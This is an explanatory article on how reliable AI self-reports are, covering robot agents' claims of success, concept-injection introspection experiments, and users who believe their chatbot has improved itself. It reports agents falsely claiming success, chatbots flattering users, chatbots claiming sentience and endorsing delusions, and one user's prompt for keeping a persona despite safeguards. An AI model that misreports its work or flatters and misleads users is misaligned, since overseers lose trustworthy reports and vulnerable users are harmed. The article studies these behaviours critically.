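| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| of which the agent claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| of which the agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| of which the agent admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| of which the agent made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Of Astra's 57 claims of success, 54 were correct. For Opus 5, 36 of 49 were correct in one harness and 30 of 41 in the other. Some attempts ended without a claim because they ran out of time or moves, so the missing claims are not errors of judgment.

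Astra's record looks much better, partly because it succeeded more often and so had fewer chances to make a false claim. It failed only 20 times, so its true rate of false claims could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Astra also ran in a different harness from Opus 5, which may explain some of the difference.

How far to trust an agent's claims of success depends heavily on how often it succeeds. Suppose Astra succeeded at only 10% of a harder set of tasks, but still claimed success after 98% of its successes and 15% of its failures. In 100 attempts, it would make about 10 true claims and 13 or 14 false ones, so only about 42% of its claims would be true. An agent that is honest and careful on routine work can therefore be unreliable when it reports a rare achievement.

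*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a group calling itself the Joint Research Team, describes how some of these false claims arise. In one simulated task, Astra had to hang a mug on a peg. The handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, and Astra treated this as evidence that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. In another task, Astra moved four eggs into a holder and reported that they had stayed in place, but the attempt earned only partial credit.

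In a third case, Astra had evidence against its own report but didn't resolve the conflict. It reported that four jigsaw pieces formed the required rectangle, but also noted that the task hadn't ended, which it would have if the rectangle were complete. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart again. The team gives these cases as examples and doesn't say how common they are. In the team's later tests on real robots, a person judged each attempt by the physical outcome rather than by Astra's statement.

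All of these cases can be explained without an intention to deceive. Astra seems to have described what it saw in misleading images. Checking the peg is the remedy whether or not the model meant to deceive.

### Whether something has changed inside the model

To test whether a model can detect a change in itself, researchers need to know exactly what changed, so they make the change themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them correspond to concepts. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations. He then added the pattern for a concept on some trials and nothing on others, and each time asked the model what it detected.

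In one trial, a researcher injected the concept of text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model immediately reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. The timing matters because a model that had already started writing in capitals could have inferred the concept from its own text.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and others including Lindsey, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded like this only about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. A "yes" from these models was therefore much more informative than a "no".

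Lindsey also warns that a correct report can include unsupported details. Opus 4.1 described the capital-letters thought as "overly intense", which he suspects was an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. The experiment confirmed the injection and its content but not its intensity.

There are good reasons to take models' detection of injected concepts seriously. Adding the concept "dog" to a model's activations could make it mention dogs without any self-monitoring, but it should not directly make the model say that something was injected, because the concept has no obvious link to that statement. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that a researcher named Godet found that detection stayed above chance in a version of the task without yes-or-no answers, which is evidence that injections don't just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything.

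Singh and colleagues suggest that the models in Lindsey's experiment may have detected only that something was unusual. Every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model that could detect only oddness would get the same score as one that could detect injections. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labeled these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer "someone manipulated the text," Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

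This doesn't settle the matter for Claude, because Singh and colleagues could test only open models. They argue that a correct report can come from a very simple mechanism, but they don't claim that models lack the ability to introspect. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large could pass Lindsey's test without representing anything about its own states. That may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a report is reliable, as long as they know what else can trigger it.

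Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* repeated the experiment on open models and examined both the words they produced and the scores they assigned to possible next words. The scores showed traces of an injection even when the model's answer denied it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which light retraining raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The retrained model also named the injected concept 71.2% of the time when that concept had not appeared in training. However, such training might teach a model to detect only this kind of change rather than reveal a general ability.

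*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a benchmark by Emilio Ferrara, alters one part of a model's computation while the model works on an ordinary test question, then asks the model what changed. Some runs, called sham runs, alter nothing, so a model that always reports a change does no better than chance. A user who asks only the chatbot they believe has evolved has no sham runs. They could copy this control by putting the same question to a fresh session with no saved text. If that session also reports having evolved, the first answer is no evidence that the week of conversation changed the chatbot.

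### Why knowing about improvement requires a record

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions follow a lasting change in its behavior. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, they trained it on 1,000 samples of another model's answers. On questions where its behavior then changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new answers.

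This is probably the best evidence that a model's account of itself can keep up with changes. But GPT-4o did not report that it had changed. It predicted what it would do now, much as a person can know their present height without knowing whether they have grown since spring. Improvement is a difference between two scores:

$$\text{improvement} = s_{\text{now}} - s_{\text{earlier}}$$

Even perfect introspection could give a model only its current score. The earlier score has to come from saved text, the user, or a test log, because a retrained model no longer contains its earlier version and chatting doesn't change the weights.

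A chatbot whose weights have not changed could try to get around this by predicting how it would answer without its saved notes and comparing that with how it answers now. But this is the kind of forecast that failed for long answers in Binder and colleagues' experiments. It is also unnecessary, because anyone could open a session without the notes and see how the chatbot answers.

Asking the model to estimate its own score on two occasions would not work well either. Suppose it estimates the share of puzzles it can solve on Monday and again on Sunday, and each estimate is typically off by 10 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the difference between the estimates will typically be off by

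$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

so a real gain of 10 points would be lost in the noise. If the model overestimated itself equally both times, the errors would cancel, but nobody could know that without the real scores.

The record also has to contain measurements. A chatbot that reads a saved note on Sunday with the words "our conversations have reached a new depth" will treat an earlier claim as support for a gain that nobody measured. If the note were "solved 48 of 120 puzzles on Monday", the chatbot could compare that score with Sunday's and correctly report any gain. Anyone else with both scores could do the same, and the chatbot's confidence would not make the report more accurate.

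Models may judge their own changes badly even when they can see their scores, as Lehmann and Vahdati's harness experiment suggested. Binder and colleagues' design could be extended to test this directly. Before each held-out test, the self-improving system would forecast how much its latest change had raised its score. A second model would see the same code, notes and past scores and forecast the same gain. If the system's forecasts beat both the second model's and a constant guess such as "no change", the system would have some privileged knowledge of its own progress. If they only matched the second model's, they might still be useful, but they would come from the code, notes and past scores that both models saw.

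### How much a self-report is worth

Self-reports do carry information in some settings, and the experiments make it possible to say how much. The weight of a report depends on how much more often the system makes it when it is true than when it is false:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The odds that the claim is true, once the model has made it, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this number. For Astra's claims of success on the robot tasks, the weight is 98.2% divided by 15%, or about 6.5. Opus 5's claims have a weight of about 3 in either harness. Even if the false alarm rate for concept injection were as high as 1%, a "yes" from Claude would have a weight of about 20.

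These figures are respectable and may improve. Training made self-prediction and injection detection far more accurate, and the internal scores in *Latent Introspection* suggest that some models have information they don't yet report. A model can also report things that would take an outsider a long time to find. If an agent reports that a particular test failed, its developers know where to look first, even if they would never trust its report that everything passed.

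However, each figure applies only to the kind of report the researchers tested. Astra's 6.5 comes from physical tasks that had ended minutes earlier, with the final scene in front of the camera. It can't be applied to the statement "I have grown past what my makers built", because that statement has no hidden checker and no agreed final state.

To weigh a chatbot's claim that it reasons better than it did last week, someone would have to measure how often chatbots make this claim when they have improved on held-out problems and how often they make it when they have not. If 9 in 10 improved chatbots and 9 in 10 unimproved ones made the claim, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, and the claim would not change the odds that the chatbot had improved.

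## How users mistake a chatbot's narration for improvement

After a long conversation, people can be convinced by a chatbot's claim that it has improved, even if they know how little such claims prove. In July 2025, a programmer who posts as The Dao of Bayes started a thread called *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The programmer wrote in the opening post that a chatbot "demonstrates recursive self-improvement", catches its own reasoning errors as it makes them, and reports experiences that persist across sessions.

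The Dao of Bayes, who had read the forum for about 15 years, conceded in the post that the chatbot was "probably just a stochastic parrot", asked readers for tests that it might fail, and let them change the criteria as much as they liked. But the post included no scores, and The Dao of Bayes at first withheld the prompt in case it was dangerous to share, so nobody else could try it.

The first person to reply asked whether the chatbot was actually getting better at solving problems, and gave progress on ARC-AGI as an example. The Dao of Bayes answered that it seemed to be improving but that this was "currently very subjective". In response to the ARC-AGI example, The Dao of Bayes said that the chatbot was bad at visual tasks, and that nobody would conclude that a blind person wasn't conscious because they failed such tasks. Poor vision could explain a low score, but it wouldn't stop the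 score from rising. A user can also enter the grids from ARC-AGI's first two versions as rows of numbers instead of images.

The thread then turned mostly to consciousness. The Dao of Bayes could not find a text-chat test that a six-year-old would pass and the chatbot would fail. But a chatbot that passed every such test on both the first day and the last would have shown no improvement.

The Dao of Bayes had noticed one real change. Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the first model not to fail any test of this kind. But Anthropic produced that change by training a new model, so someone opening Sonnet 4 for the first time would have benefited too. The Dao of Bayes wrote later in the thread that the ordinary model, without the special prompt, passed the vast majority of the tests. The tests therefore could not show that the special prompt, or the conversations that followed, had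 made the chatbot better.

### A reversal test that needs no reversal

Commenters proposed several tests that were too hard to be useful, such as beating a chess engine or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. One commenter then suggested some that a six-year-old could plausibly pass. In one, the chatbot had to reverse the word "mississipi" (spelled that way), replace every "i" with an "e", and reverse the result.

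This looks like a test of reversing words, which language models often find awkward because they read text in chunks rather than letter by letter. But it can be passed without reversing anything. Let $R$ stand for reversing a word $w$ and $S$ for replacing each "i" with an "e". Since $S$ treats every letter separately, it makes no difference whether it comes before or after a reversal, and two reversals cancel out:

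$$R(S(R(w))) = S(R(R(w))) = S(w)$$

Either way, the answer is "messessepe". The prompted chatbot pointed out this shortcut and used it in the reply that The Dao of Bayes posted in *Asking for a Friend (AI Research Protocols)*. Finding a shortcut is good problem-solving, but the correct answer doesn't show whether the chatbot can reverse a word. Asking it to write a string of random letters backwards, instead of a familiar name, would have tested that.

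The comparison with an ordinary chatbot was also loose. The Dao of Bayes linked to an unprompted ChatGPT session in which ChatGPT made mistakes and corrected them after a few hints. The chatbot at the center of the thread was Claude, so the two answers may have come from different models. There was also only one example of each.

The same commenter made a better proposal, predicting that if the underlying model stayed fixed, its talk of recursion, observing its own thoughts and persistent memory would not lead to sustained gains in cognitive performance across sessions. Keeping the model fixed rules out a new model as the cause of any gains, and only gains that outlast a single conversation count. A paired before-and-after test could show that the prediction is false.

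The commenter acknowledged that this would take more work, and The Dao of Bayes replied that a better post was on the way. In comments later that month, The Dao of Bayes reported that a "conscious" Claude responded better to correction, but called this "fairly subjective". Some professional programmers had started using the prompt at work, but The Dao of Bayes considered this "hardly any sort of proof".

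### How the impression forms

Mills (2025) wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* for people in this position. The post describes a recurring pattern in which the chatbot picks a name, often "Nova", helps the user discover a new framework that often involves evolution or recursion, and then tells the user that their conversations have awakened it.

Mills traces the pattern to training. A language model starts as a text predictor that is very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. Further training makes it respond as one consistent character and favors replies that people rate highly. The chatbot can then infer from a user's questions what sort of conversation they would enjoy, and provide it. Mills offers this explanation as a very good guess rather than an established fact, and later studies support parts of it.

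The user usually supplies the theme without noticing. Mills quotes a Reddit user who had a psychotic episode about a week after first using a chatbot. This person had been playing with the idea that the chatbot was conscious, and only realized in hindsight that they had asked leading questions and received leading answers. The Dao of Bayes led Claude more deliberately, by getting it to notice itself as an entity and skip the question of whether this was real. If Claude became reluctant, The Dao of Bayes reassured it that the exploration was authentic. This probably felt like an open-minded conversation to the person doing it, and none of it was a trick to get around Claude's safeguards.

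The model then continues the theme in the first person. A sentence like "I am stepping back to watch my own thinking" fits the conversation whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. The Dao of Bayes argued that such statements couldn't be role-play, because other chatbots admitted they were playing a role while Claude insisted it was not. But a model playing an awakened AI would also deny that it was playing a role, so Claude's denial isn't evidence either way.

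The Dao of Bayes also found it hard to believe that Claude, a model known for disliking deception, would keep inventing the same detailed lie. Mills's explanation doesn't require a lie, since a model may simply mirror the user's mood. A commenter from the company AE Studio replied to Mills with a then unpublished finding that also suggests the model may not be lying. When researchers suppressed a model's deception-related features, it became more likely to affirm that it had experiences. Even if such statements are sincere in some sense, a sincere report can be wrong, as the introspection experiments showed, and a report of having experiences is not evidence of how many problems the model can solve.

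A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will confirm the user's suspicion that it has changed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gave models information about a user, either as past conversations or as a memory profile, and measured how much they agreed with that user. Agreement increased in every model except GPT 5.1. With Llama 4 Scout, past conversations were associated with a 25% increase. Artificial conversations had a similar effect on some models, so in those models the presence of earlier text may matter more than what it reveals about the user.

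*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the effects of personal content and conversation length separately in 14 models. A profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14, by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points. Conversation that reflected the user's persona raised it in 13, compared with conversation about science and technology. But adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal content lowered the rate by 1.45 points on average. The study tested only one length, so a longer conversation might have a different effect. Still, a chatbot may not become more agreeable over a week of debugging, though it often will if the user spends that time talking about themselves.

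### How saved text keeps the persona going

Saved memory can carry a persona and the user's beliefs into a new conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) put false or extreme opinions into a model's saved memories and then asked it neutral questions. Models tended to repeat the user's beliefs, flatter the user's self-image, and defer to the user's claimed expertise. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for the same problem in agents with long-term memory, where an old belief can come back in a new task that calls for factual evidence.

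*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Models that used memory notes extracted from the conversation were more sycophantic than models that read it in full, and the extraction step accounted for much of the increase. One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's side of the conversation, which suggests that the notes had kept the user's mistaken belief and lost the chatbot's correction. If so, a note could preserve "the user believes I am evolving" and drop the doubts the chatbot expressed at the time.

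Some users save the persona by hand. In another comment, The Dao of Bayes said that most of their prompts came from asking Claude to write a prompt that would get it back to its current state. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked for a ritual message that would maintain the chatbot's personality despite safeguards, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

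A user who keeps whichever message best revives a chatbot's personality is selecting for a vivid personality, and will probably get one after enough revisions. The loop in Zhang and colleagues' coding agent is similar, except that their search favored versions that solved more tasks.

The user may then mistake the richer language for greater ability. Models overuse the word "profound", but according to The Dao of Bayes, they stop once someone points out its dictionary definition. A single remark can thus remove profound-sounding language, and there is no reason to think this makes the model worse at solving problems. Adding such language is probably just as easy, so users have good reason not to treat it as a sign of greater ability.

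In July 2025, a prominent venture capitalist posted ChatGPT screenshots about a pattern that the chatbot had supposedly "recognized and sealed". The text closely resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror fiction in the form of official reports. Readers who knew the site recognized the style, but others could easily mistake the codes and formal headings for signs of a discovery.

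### How common this is

Nobody has measured how many users come to believe their chatbot is improving itself. The available figures are counts of related things in unusual groups of people.

In July 2025, LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts to the site about an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed a number closer to eight, up from less than one. The Dao of Bayes repeated Raemon's estimate as ten a month, which made the experience seem much rarer than it was. Mills wrote in response to Raemon's request for a post that could talk such people out of the belief.

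These numbers can't show how common the belief is among all chatbot users. The number of posts depends on how many people hold the belief and how many of them choose LessWrong, and chatbots were sending people there. In a 20-minute check, every chatbot that Raemon's team or readers tried suggested the site as a place for this kind of writing. A rise from one post a day to eight could therefore come entirely from new recommendations.

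Eight months later, Raemon saw far fewer such posts, but many new users were submitting machine learning experiments they had run with ChatGPT over several months. These submissions sounded plausible at first but usually didn't explain why the experiment mattered. Other users reported that Claude urgently wanted to speak to its creators. So the drop in one kind of post doesn't show that fewer people were misreading their chatbots.

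Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbot messages had signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A language model labeled the messages. On a sample of 560, its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human labelers.

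The 19 users volunteered, many through a support group, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The percentages therefore describe conversations that went badly and can't show how often that happens. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy an ordinary user encounters. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such claims may keep people talking, and longer conversations may also make the claims more likely.

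Press reports have the same limitation, because journalists look for severe cases. *Rolling Stone* reported in May 2025 on people who felt they were losing relatives to spiritual fantasies built with chatbots, and *Futurism* reported the next month on users who had ended up in psychiatric care or jail. The most relevant account is a Reddit post that Mills quotes. The writer's partner believed he was creating the world's "first truly recursive ai" and was growing at an extraordinary pace himself. The post is anonymous and secondhand, and the writer doesn't say whether the chatbot had become better at anything.

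Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such a review can miss people whose doctors never asked about chatbots, and it can't establish whether the chatbot made a patient ill or the patient was already becoming ill. Nationally representative surveys of American adults have wider samples, and they found that 16% had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. These figures show that many people have personal conversations with chatbots, but they don't measure what those people come to believe about the chatbots.

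To get a useful estimate of how many users make this mistake, researchers would need to ask a random sample of users whether their chatbot had become more capable through their conversations, then test the chatbots of those who said yes. Without the test, researchers could not distinguish mistaken users from those who were right, such as someone whose saved instructions had improved the chatbot's answers.

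### What companies changed

In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users too much, and the company withdrew it. That August, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT respond with more empathy, point people to crisis services, and send conversations for human review when someone seemed likely to cause physical harm. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic added mental health restrictions to Claude and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in November, and in December 42 state attorneys general wrote a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

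Most of these changes concern people in danger, so a chatbot that tells a healthy, curious user it has evolved might not trigger any of them. The best independent evidence on whether newer models behave better comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 589 stretches of real conversation, nearly all from people in the chat-log study, and had newer models write the next reply in each. Another model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 harmful behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

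The original chatbots had shown delusional behavior in 86.2% of these replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This gap exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had picked the conversations for their harmful replies. When they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of the improvement, and it is still large.

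Progress on sycophancy was smaller. GPT-5.4 was sycophantic in about 21% of replies, down from 35.5% for GPT-4o but about the same as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Other companies' newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than the smaller Haiku 4.5 to encourage a personal relationship (27.0% versus 13.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behavior in 64.1% of replies.

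With 100 more messages of earlier conversation, delusional behavior rose by about 4 points and relationship behavior by about 6. The added messages came from the same troubled conversations, not from neutral technical discussion, so this is consistent with the finding that length alone has little effect. A test on short excerpts may therefore make a model look safer than it would be after months of use.

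*DelusionEval* can't identify which of the company's changes helped, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in many ways. It also tests one reply at a time. After each reply, the next test goes back to the original conversation, so it doesn't measure how a model's early replies would have changed the rest of the conversation, for better or worse. The conversations come from only 18 people, and the judge agreed with human labels about 78% of the time.

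### What users get right

A user who says a chatbot gives better answers than it did last week may well be right, since examples, instructions and saved notes can all help. The Dao of Bayes reported teaching a model to do the reversal puzzle accurately, which it could not do untaught, and objected that commenters put too much weight on a first failure when the question was whether the chatbot could learn. A six-year-old would probably fail at first too.

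That question is reasonable and close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The puzzle was a poor way to answer it, because the model may have learned the shortcut and still been unable to reverse a word. If the user had taught the model properly, with an instruction to number the letters and copy them out from last to first, different results would support different claims.

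| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gets one word right after several hints | The hints helped with that word |
| With the instruction saved, it reverses new words in a fresh session that it would otherwise get wrong | The chatbot and its notes are better at this task, because the user improved them |
| It writes its own instructions, tests them on practice words, keeps the best, and then does better on new words | The system improved itself at this task |
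| From the same starting point and practice, its later version writes better instructions for other tasks than its first-day version did | The system became better at improving itself |

The Dao of Bayes's account fits the first row and perhaps the second. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, doubts that even the third row would count, because a prompt is not part of the model and so the "self" hasn't improved. It's true that the model's weights haven't improved, but the system as a whole can, as Zhang and colleagues' coding agent showed. Another commenter there more usefully distinguishes repeated improvement from improvement in the ability to improve. Only the fourth row would show the latter.

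Part of the gain may also come from the user learning to ask better questions. To check this, someone like The Dao of Bayes could give the saved notes to a friend who has never used the chatbot and have the friend ask a fixed list of questions with and without the notes. If the notes made no difference to the friend's results, most of the improvement probably came from the user's skill.

The Dao of Bayes's views changed over time. In a later post, The Dao of Bayes still called "I've awakened ChatGPT" a reasonable claim, but said the mistake was to assume that this meant a human-like consciousness. In a reply to a critic, they admitted giving "way too much credit to the basic script" and too little to the conversations that followed. When another user shared their own special prompt, The Dao of Bayes asked whether it helped an AI count letters, reverse strings or do better on an IQ test.
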